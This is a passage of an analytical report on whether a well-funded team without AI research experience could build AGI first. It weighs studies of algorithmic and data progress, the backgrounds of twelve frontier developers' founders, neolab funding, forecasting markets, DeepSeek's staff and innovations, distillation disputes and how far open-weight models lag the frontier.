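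MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, which affects what it can show about catching up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers with fixed budgets to developers whose budgets grow exponentially, assuming that both benefit from the same improvements in methods and hardware. It proves that the gap between them eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, such as the length of task a system can complete, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely. AGI as defined here is a fixed standard, so a follower could eventually reach it.

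### Methods that need scale

Older estimates put algorithmic progress much higher than the MIT study does. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, because they saw little sign in their data that the savings differed.

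Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption with experiments. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7-fold, so lists of individual improvements can overstate their combined effect.

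Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching to a basic transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule, which changed how developers divide compute between parameters and data, cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total reduction.

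The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so extrapolating to frontier scale is a long step, and a small error in the measured trend would make a big difference. But later work on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, supports the same conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues counted that design as a constant twofold gain, whereas Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain and another that found a 20-fold gain, both growing with compute.

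Algorithmic progress helps a rich outsider more than a poor one. At a tiny compute budget of about 10¹⁶ operations, it may have brought only a 20-fold gain in total. A newcomer with a frontier budget can copy the transformer and the Chinchilla rule from published papers and get the full benefit at once. This is the best statistical support for the idea that a team can achieve a lot with existing algorithms and money.

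Money might also help a team find the next such method. Forethought argues that large budgets make the advantage of these methods more obvious. Even a badly built transformer might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, where a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient. A team with a lot of compute might therefore need less research judgement to notice a breakthrough. But incumbents already have that compute, and can look for methods whose benefits don't show up in small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett studied 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that for those needing significant resources, the requirements doubled every year.

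*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the same history. Developers may have found methods that work best at scale because they planned to scale up and looked for methods that suited that plan. If so, the pattern reflects their choices as well as the nature of the technology. A newcomer with a large budget benefits from those choices, since most published research already suits its plans.

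### Better data and the people who make it

The claim gives better data as much weight as compute, and several recent studies agree that data matter a great deal. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest amount of compute they tested, 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data since 2019 was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in model design was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Together, the two improvements were equivalent to using about 15 times as much compute, much less than the 44 times you would get by multiplying them.

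The datasets improved because researchers collected more text and selected it better. In 2019 the standard was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 researchers had collections drawn from the whole web and were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

Byrnes reached a similar split for nanochat, a small public training program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. For $73, nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of an 8-fold gain from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from optimisation for particular hardware. An outsider can get the whole saving by downloading the program, but the resulting model will only perform as well as one from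 2019.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on model design hardly mattered. They think it mainly made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. A small experiment that measures efficiency can't detect that benefit. Newcomers get many of these solutions from published designs, but they may meet new problems if they try to build a larger model than anyone has before.

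Data quality may also matter less in bigger models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample after many passes through it, and adding documents with their words in random order could even help. Enough compute can therefore replace careful filtering. For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving out the filter might improve results from about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 250 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.5, so for now even a very rich outsider would need people who know how to choose data.

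Choosing data well is largely a research skill. Someone has to invent a filter, train models with and without it, and judge whether a gain in a small model will carry over to a large one. A team could skip this work by using the best public dataset, but everyone else could use it too. To gain an advantage, the team would need better data than the incumbents, who already pay experts to write private training material and build practice environments.

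The claim's contrast between data and new algorithms is also becoming less clear. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, attributes progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to scaling up, but reports signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. His examples include new architectures at DeepSeek and Google and the methods that made reinforcement learning work for language models. He credits the success of reinforcement learning partly to data, because it needs a model that already succeeds at some of its tasks, and better training data had produced such models. A team that bought data and compute but ignored new algorithms would have missed much of the progress since 2024.

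## Who has built the leading systems, and who is funded to build the next

None of those regressions includes data on what a developer's staff did before joining, so they can't show whether a team of novices has ever come close to the frontier. We have to look instead at the founders of the leading developers.

### Twelve developers

Most of the developers in the table below were close to the frontier in mid-2026. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which ranked 85 models in June, placed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) in the top 14. In July Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm behind the index, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and praised Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 for its performance at a low price. Mistral, the weakest entry, was a few months behind the leaders in 2024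 but about a year and a half behind by early 2026.

A developer counts as an outsider team only if nobody who led its technical work at the start had published AI research, earned a doctorate in AI or held a job developing AI methods. For companies that already had other businesses, such as Meta and Xiaomi, the start is when they set up the group that went on to build their models.

| Developer | Early money | Technical leaders at the start | Their earlier research | Chief executive a researcher? |
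|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2010) | Founders Fund, Elon Musk and others; Google from 2014 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg | Neuroscience of memory; theory of machine intelligence | Yes |
| OpenAI (2015) | Donors including Musk; Microsoft from 2019 | Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman | Sutskever: image recognition and translation; Brockman: none | No |
| Anthropic (2021) | Jaan Tallinn and others; later Google and Amazon | Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown | GPT-3 and scaling laws at OpenAI | Yes |
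| xAI (2023) | Musk and outside investors | Igor Babuschkin, Christian Szegedy, Jimmy Ba | Game-playing AI at DeepMind; training methods that most of the field uses | No |
| Meta (2013) | Meta | Yann LeCun | Neural networks for images | No |
| Mistral (2023) | Venture funds | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | Chinchilla at DeepMind; Llama at Meta | Yes |
| DeepSeek (2023) | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | Liang Wenfeng and a young research team | Machine learning for trading; university research | Doubtful |
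| Moonshot (2023) | Venture funds, then Alibaba | Yang Zhilin | Language models that handle long texts | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen, 2023) | Alibaba | Zhou Jingren, Lin Junyang | Large data systems; models that combine text and images | No |
| Zhipu (2019) | Venture funds and Chinese technology companies | Tang Jie | Data mining and knowledge graphs at Tsinghua University | Yes |
| MiniMax (2021) | miHoYo, a games company, and venture funds | Yan Junjie | Computer vision at SenseTime | Yes |
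| Xiaomi (MiMo, 2025) | Xiaomi | Luo Fuli | Language models at DeepSeek | No |

By this rule, none of the twelve was an outsider team, though a few cases are arguable. DeepSeek is the closest to being one. Liang ran a fund that used machine learning to choose trades, which may or may not count as research, but many of the young people Liang hired had published AI papers at university. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in April 2025, months before Luo announced joining, so someone else may have led the first training run. But Xiaomi had employed AI researchers for years, including Daniel Povey, who created the speech-recognition toolkit Kaldi.

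The other doubts matter less, because each team included someone with AI research experience. Hassabis had published on the brain rather than AI, but Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine intelligence. Zhou's own papers were mostly about databases, but Lin had experience with large models. Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025 under Alexandr Wang, who had built a data-labelling company and was not a researcher. Its new chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, came from OpenAI, so Meta's team had research experience even if we count only from the reorganisation.

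### Who pays and who builds

Researchers do the technical work at AI companies, while outsiders often fund them and sometimes run them. Five of the twelve companies had a chief executive with no research background, six had a researcher, and DeepSeek could be counted either way. Outsiders were more common among the funders. Tallinn helped write Skype, miHoYo makes video games and High-Flyer trades shares.

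A rich person with no background in AI can own a leading laboratory. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it had a model near the frontier within two years, but he got there by hiring people from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. Nearly everyone who has faced this hiring dilemma has so far chosen the experts. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Lei Jun at Xiaomi did so even though they were spending their own companies' money and didn't need famous names to impress venture capitalists. They could have put bright novices in charge if they thought novices would do as well.

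### What none out of twelve can tell us

Suppose that every developer near the frontier has the same chance, p, of being an outsider team, and that the twelve cases are independent. The probability that none of them is an outsider team is then (1 − p)¹². To get a 95% upper bound on p, we find the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

If the true rate were above 22%, we would see a record this one-sided less than one time in 20. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, puts the likely rate much lower, at 1 in 14, or about 7%. The sample is so small that counting DeepSeek as an outsider team would raise the upper bound from 22% to 34%.

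Even that range is too precise, because the cases aren't independent. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Luo went from DeepSeek to Xiaomi. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and Fortune (2024) counted the company among the start-ups of a "Meta AI mafia". Yang, who founded Moonshot, studied at Tsinghua under Tang, who founded Zhipu. The AI Corner, a newsletter, describes a slide from a new company's investor pitch that lists founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as former members of the same Google teams.

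The twelve developers belong to about six lineages: Google and its offshoots, Meta, the Tsinghua pair, DeepSeek with Xiaomi, Alibaba, and MiniMax. With six independent cases instead of twelve, the upper bound is 39%.

Investors' preferences cause a bigger problem. Ámbito's *Neolabs* explains that scientific credentials and time at a top laboratory can be strong signals to investors, who have no product or revenue to judge. The Next Web (2026) described the founding team of one neolab, Recursive Superintelligence, as "built to signal credibility". If investors rarely fund novices, we would see few novices near the frontier even if they were just as good. If novice teams made up 5% of well-funded attempts and succeeded as often as everyone else, there would still be a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of finding none among twelve successful developers.

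Defenders of the claim would also point out that p is the share of successful developers that are outsider teams, whereas they care about the share of outsider teams that succeed. Estimating that requires knowing how many rich outsider teams have tried. If only two had tried and both had failed, the 95% upper bound on their chance of success would be 78%. If none had tried, the record would be no evidence of their chance of success.

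That is a fair defence of the idea that novices could build AGI. It supports less strongly the idea that they will build it first, because they can't do that without funding. Funders' preference for experience would have to weaken, or someone very rich would have to back novices despite it.

### Where the new money goes

So far, investors show little sign of changing their minds. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Radical Ventures, which invests in neolabs, counts more than 40 of them and $40 billion raised over three years.

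The totals differ because there is no agreed definition of a neolab. Radical Ventures describes neolabs as typically founded by scientists and engineers from leading companies or universities, so the totals might leave out a well-funded team with no AI research experience. Such a team would still have trouble going unnoticed if it were buying as many chips as the claim requires.

Of the companies Singh describes, Safe Superintelligence has raised the most. Sutskever founded it in June 2024, after leaving his job as OpenAI's chief scientist, and raised $1 billion within four months. It later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion, and a $5 billion investment from Nvidia brought its reported funding to $8 billion. It has not released any research or products.

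Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after serving as OpenAI's chief technology officer, and raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Her background was in engineering and product management, but the lab's chief scientist, John Schulman, had helped found OpenAI and had developed one of the standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The company sells Tinker, a service for customising models, and has released its own models, which are not yet near the frontier. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave the company's small Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index with 65, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

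Discovery Loop has an even more experienced team. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started it in 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Head Topics' *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round for AI Research* reports that it already has 43 people and has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. In the launch announcement, which Jacobs and Dean published through Radical Ventures, Dean wrote that the founders had worked together for 14 to 30 years. He also said that automating research well requires strong expertise in machine learning and large-scale systems. Dean has an interest in saying so, but the investors who put $1.2 billion into the seed round evidently agreed.

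Mirendil also aims to automate research. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, co-led a team at Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Harsh Mehta, built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research. Rojas (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* that they started with 20 researchers and engineers from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In October 2026 the company announced that one researcher, working with AI agents that wrote more than 99% of the code, had pretrained a model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in compute. If one person can do that, a large staff of veterans may matter less than it used to. But this researcher was surrounded by experts, and a novice might not know what to ask the agents for or when to distrust their answers.

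None of these companies has the money to win on scale. The 29 neolabs in The Economist's count raised about $0.8 billion each on average, and their total was less than half of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The neolabs are mostly betting on new methods, or on automating the search for them. Nobody seems to have backed the plan considered in this report, which is to give novices enough money to outscale everyone else with existing methods.

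### Flapping Airplanes

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco neolab founded in late 2025, has deliberately hired inexperienced people. It wants to train AI systems on far less data. It launched in January 2026 with $180 million, then raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, according to *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, October 2026). It had a couple of dozen people and no product at the time. In under a year it had raised almost as much as Mirendil or Discovery Loop, so investors' preference for experience isn't absolute.

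Its investors emphasize the team's youth. Cahn, in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, calls it the "young person's AGI lab" and says its founders want people who would otherwise have started a doctorate or joined a trading firm. According to Cahn, one of the founders' core beliefs is that AI research is "a domain learnable by anyone that is smart and ambitious". That belief is close to premise 4, that a team can learn missing know-how in time, and Sequoia, Cahn's firm, has funded founders who hold it.

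The founders are less inexperienced than this suggests:

- Ben Spector, who was 25 at the launch, had been a doctoral student at Stanford under the AI researcher Chris Ré. He was the first author of *ThunderKittens* (2024), which presents a toolkit for writing the small programs that run AI models quickly on graphics chips. That alone disqualifies the company as an outsider team.
- Asher Spector, Ben's brother, was 26. Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026) claims him as an alumnus, and he then completed a doctorate in statistics at Stanford. Statistics overlaps heavily with machine learning, so he is a borderline case.
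- Aidan Smith worked for three years at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, while studying at Georgia Tech. Of the three, he comes closest to being an outsider.

The staff also include both experienced researchers and young people. *Better Wings*, by Alphabet's venture arm GV, mentions "high-school prodigies, math olympians, and gritty researchers". Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* says the company pairs world-class researchers with exceptional young people, and the founders have said they also hire people who have worked on large systems. Investors and founders both have reason to make the company sound unusual, yet even they describe a team that includes experts.

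Flapping Airplanes also rejects the claim's main technical assumption. Its founders think current methods waste data and want radically different ones, and Cahn says the company starts from the view that scale alone isn't enough. If it reached AGI first, that would be good evidence that inexperience can help people find new ideas, but it would also mean that the company had needed a new idea, contrary to the claim.

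### Forecasts of who will be first

Several forecasting questions put an upper limit on outsider teams' chances, though forecasters haven't been asked about such teams directly. *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* opened in August 2025 on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. That year its forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026 they gave Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%, with 10.5% for "Other". Anthropic's gain helped raise the three companies' combined share from 74.0% to 81.1%.

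Manifold, where people bet play money, had a market called *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* To count, an AI must be able to match human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 and paid up to the median salary for the job. In November 2025 the odds were as follows.

| Who reveals AGI first | Probability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI or Microsoft | 29% |
| Google DeepMind | 24% |
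| Anthropic | 12% |
| xAI or another Musk company | 10% |
| Another specific company | 10% |
| A government or group of governments | 9% |
| Meta | 6% |
| A university, non-profit or independent researcher | 0.7% |

Under the rules, an outsider company would count as "another specific company", which needn't be famous in AI. Credit goes to whoever leads the research rather than whoever pays for it, so a rich outsider who only funded Stanford's researchers wouldn't win.

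The wording of each question affects its odds. If nobody has revealed AGI by 2030, the Manifold market resolves to whoever has made the most progress, which favours today's leaders. The Metaculus question stays open until the end of 2075, long enough for new companies to form and compete, yet "Other" got only about a one in ten chance. The Information found two other Manifold markets with a different favourite, Google DeepMind.

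A different forecasting question might cover an outsider team backed by a state. In October 2026, Metaculus gave an 11% chance that the group responsible for the first AGI would be part of a government project, and an 87% chance that it would be part of a for-profit corporation. States can also hire experts, so most of that 11% probably reflects teams with AI research experience.

These are small groups of forecasters, fewer than 100 on the main Metaculus question, and they may be extrapolating from the companies they know. FutureSearch listed the criteria for its forecast of who would lead at the end of 2026: model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of research. The five companies it compared on model quality were all incumbents. A rich outside team might be able to buy compute and some data, but it would start behind on the rest.

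Taken at face value, the 10.5% for "Other" covers the Chinese developers, all the neolabs and any outsider team. Even if outsider teams accounted for a tenth of it, which seems generous when nobody can name one, their chance of being first would be about 1%.

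## Newcomers that came close to the frontier

Of the twelve developers, DeepSeek is the closest to an outsider team, and it is the best-known example that seems to support the claim. The hedge fund High-Flyer set it up in 2023 and staffed it largely with recent graduates. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with results close to those of OpenAI's o1.

### A hedge fund's laboratory

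High-Flyer had already succeeded as an outsider. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Yu (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that he and his core team had started with no experience in quantitative trading, which uses computer models to pick investments. Six years later, the fund managed 100 billion yuan.

Liang hired for DeepSeek in the same way. He said he preferred ability to experience, and that most of the core technical posts were filled by new graduates and people one or two years out of university. In his view, an experienced person will say at once how to do something, while a beginner keeps trying until they find a method that suits the situation. But he also said that a company with short-term goals is right to look for experienced people. That advice applies to a team that wants to reach AGI first, because its goal is short-term.

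DeepSeek also had a long head start on other newcomers. High-Flyer founded an AI company in 2019 and spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster of 1,100 graphics chips. By 2021 it was investing a billion yuan in a second cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At most five companies in China had that many when Yu's article appeared. Fortune (2025) calls the purchase critical, because the United States later restricted sales of such chips to China. Many of High-Flyer's original staff had worked on AI, and some moved to DeepSeek temporarily while it was recruiting. Liang had studied AI at Zhejiang University.

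The project could reasonably be dated from 2019, in which case the experience High-Flyer gained after that shouldn't count against the claim. Liang and the early staff still wouldn't be novices, though. The earlier start would also add four years to the 20 months between DeepSeek's launch and R1, which makes the example less encouraging for a team in a hurry.

### Were the graduates beginners?

Zegart and Johnston (2025) argue in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than people thought. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers, and found records for 211. The median researcher had 249 citations. The median was 501 for the 31 people who had worked on all five papers. The people who wrote the system card for o1, OpenAI's safety report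 on that model, had a median of 338.

The comparison is uneven because it includes only DeepSeek's most committed researchers but everyone on OpenAI's list. Across the full lists, DeepSeek's authors had published more papers than OpenAI's (a median of 24 against 16) but had fewer citations. DeepSeek's list also includes business staff and data labellers.

Citations are also a poor measure of what people knew when they joined. Zegart and Johnston collected their figures in February 2025, 13 months after DeepSeek's first paper, so the totals include citations to DeepSeek's own work. These citations raise the core group's totals most, since its members by definition wrote all five papers. A paper adds the same number to every author's total, whether they invented the method or labelled the data.

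The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 covering seven papers and 356 authors. The median citation count had risen to 681 for all authors and about 1,200 for the core group. Johnston and Zegart acknowledge that the rise partly reflects how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. They also give the core group's earlier median as roughly 700, although they reported 501 in their first study.

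OpenAlex can also confuse people who share a name. According to *Effect of Chinese characters on machine learning for Chinese author name disambiguation*, Chinese authors are especially hard to tell apart because so many have the same surnames and forenames. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) checked the database against the publication records of 900 researchers in China. They found 87 whose work was split between several profiles and 72 with no profile. Under the name Zhang Zhiguo, they found three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people.

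Some of Zegart and Johnston's results look like errors of this kind. They describe Liang as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026) describes a career spent entirely at Zhejiang University and his fund. Zegart and Johnston also place one member of the core group at Pharmaron, a drug-research company, and list a children's hospital among the current employers of DeepSeek's authors. They find that about a quarter of the authors had some American affiliation, whereas Liang said in July 2024 that everyone on the team behind the V2 model was local and nobody had returned from overseas. He may have exaggerated, but an average of 61 publications per author is also hard to believe for a team with so many new graduates.

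The careers of individual researchers are better evidence. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, had been first author of GraphCodeBERT, a well-known model for analysing program code, as a doctoral student. Damai Dai, another core contributor, had published on how language models store facts. In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of the July 2024 interview, Liang says the V2 team consisted mostly of new graduates from top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year and people a few years out of university. A fifth-year doctoral student in AI has little work experience but years of research experience. So Liang could truthfully call his staff inexperienced, and Zegart and Johnston could still be right that the central people were established researchers.

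Burleigh (2025), in *DeepSeek's CEO came out of nowhere*, reports that DeepSeek recruited some outsiders with a literary background to help refine its models. But they worked alongside the researchers and didn't replace them.

### What DeepSeek invented

The claim also requires a team to succeed with existing algorithms. DeepSeek used many of them, but it also developed new ones, including multi-head latent attention (MLA). A language model generates each token using information from all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value, in each of its attention heads, the parts of the network that retrieve this information. With long texts, these lists can fill a chip's memory. MLA compresses all of a token's keys and values into one short list and stores only that.

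Each layer of V2 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in every key and value. Standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while MLA stores 576. DeepSeek reported that V2's key-value cache was 93.3% smaller than that of its previous model, DeepSeek 67B. Fewer layers and lower-precision numbers contributed to the reduction.

MLA began when a young researcher, studying out of personal interest how attention designs were evolving, thought of an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. Jiang, in *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'*, says the company credited Gao Huazuo and Zeng Wangding with the key innovations. The problem was already well known, since others had shrunk the store of keys and values by making heads share them.

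DeepSeek's other main innovation was an improvement to the mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google used this design in 2020 and the French company Mistral used it before V2. DeepSeek divided the experts more finely and added a few that process every token, so that the others could specialise. V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion per token, whereas DeepSeek 67B used all 67 billion, so arithmetic per token fell by about 69%. Training costs fell by only 42.5%, partly because chips spend time sending tokens to experts on other chips.

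Defenders of the claim can reasonably reply that these methods save money, and a richer team could pay more instead. Without the 42.5% saving, training would have cost 1/0.575 ≈ 1.7 times as much, which a billionaire could afford. Liang said that companies wanting to build applications could sensibly copy the design of Meta's Llama. DeepSeek developed its own design because it was aiming for AGI with limited resources.

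R1 is harder to explain that way. OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, but it hadn't published the recipe, so DeepSeek had to work one out. A larger budget would have paid for more attempts, but DeepSeek would still have had to decide what to try. DeepSeek then published its method, so a newcomer today can start from there. Meituan and Moonshot have also both used DeepSeek's MLA in their models. This supports the idea that the basic methods are public, but it was AI researchers who published them.

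### Phones, food delivery and state money

Companies from other industries have followed DeepSeek into large models, and they too have relied on specialists. The phone maker Xiaomi recruited Luo Fuli, who leads its MiMo models, from the DeepSeek team that people cite as proof that experience doesn't matter. She is one of the 31 people in Zegart and Johnston's core group.

The history of Meituan, a food-delivery company, fits the claim more closely. In February 2023 its retired co-founder Wang Huiwen announced that he would put $50 million into building a Chinese OpenAI. He admitted that he didn't understand AI technology, but he set aside 75% of the shares for top researchers. His company, Light Year, soon agreed to merge with OneFlow, a developer of machine-learning software whose founder had worked at Microsoft Research Asia. Wang stepped down within months because of illness, and Meituan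 bought Light Year for about two billion yuan.

OneFlow's founder then left to start another company, so Light Year's recruits don't fully account for LongCat-Flash, the 560-billion-parameter model that Meituan released in 2025. Meituan also had other AI researchers, some of whom had published YOLOv6, a widely used system for recognising objects in images, in 2022.

Xiaohongshu, a social media company new to large language models, released dots.llm1 in June 2025 and reported that it performed about as well as a model Alibaba had released nine months earlier. Zhang Debing, who reportedly led the company's language-model work early on, had already worked in AI research as chief scientist at the computer-vision company DeepGlint.

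A government can buy expertise in the same way. The Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, six months after GPT-4. The model's results generally fell between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which made it one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND formula took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Abu Dhabi had little history in AI, so it paid people who had experience in the field. Several of those who built the Falcon models and their dataset worked for LightOn, a French AI start-up.

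### John Carmack's cheaper bet

John Carmack is much more of an outsider than any of these companies' technical leaders. He wrote the graphics engines for the video games Doom and Quake and was later chief technology officer of Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets. In 2018 he spent a week alone writing neural networks from scratch to learn how they worked, and the following year he left his post to work on AGI. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever gave him a reading list of about 40 papers. Carmack founded Keen Technologies in 2022 with $20 million, about an eighth of what High-Flyer had put into its second cluster.

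He thought that a handful of important ideas were still missing, and that the program for an AGI might be only tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. He was relying on new ideas rather than on outspending anyone, so he is an example of a lone outsider with a new idea rather than a rich one using old methods.

Keen didn't stay an outsider team either. In 2023 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, joined Carmack, and Keen also hired researchers from the field. In 2025 Carmack demonstrated a robot that learned to play Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. The project was meant to expose problems that don't appear in simulated games, such as the delay between deciding on a move and making it. The robot had nowhere near a frontier model's range of abilities. Keen's budget was so small that we can infer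 little from its record about what Carmack could have done with ten billion dollars.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

A newcomer can use distillation to catch up with less research skill. DeepSeek showed how well this can work by using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta.

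American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) that on 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies also said Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models.

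DeepSeek's researchers answered the earlier accusation when they published R1 in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, telling the journal's reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They said its base model had learned from ordinary web pages, some containing text written by OpenAI's models, but that they hadn't added such text deliberately. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny owing their progress to distillation, but doesn't name them.

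The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's account records. Still, Anthropic's accusation is specific, and DeepSeek's answer about R1 came before it and doesn't cover later models. If Anthropic's numbers are right, the amounts could matter. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion tokens it used to pretrain V3, but nearly a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1. MiniMax's total would be about 16 times the number of those examples.

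Access to a stronger model makes it more plausible that novices could build a capable system, but it does much less to help them build one first, because someone else has to build the stronger model. A distilled model can surpass the original if its developer adds its own training, but that requires the skills that distillation was supposed to replace. The original model's owner can also make copying harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. DeepSeek is reportedly already struggling with these restrictions.

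### How far behind the followers are

Nearly all the best Chinese models have been open-weight, so the usual measure of these companies' distance from the frontier is how long ago a proprietary model reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. DeepSeek's R1 matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 130 days before R1's release. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind.

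Other measurements have produced different results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks open-weight models over time.

| Source | What it compares with the frontier | Months behind |
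|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 |

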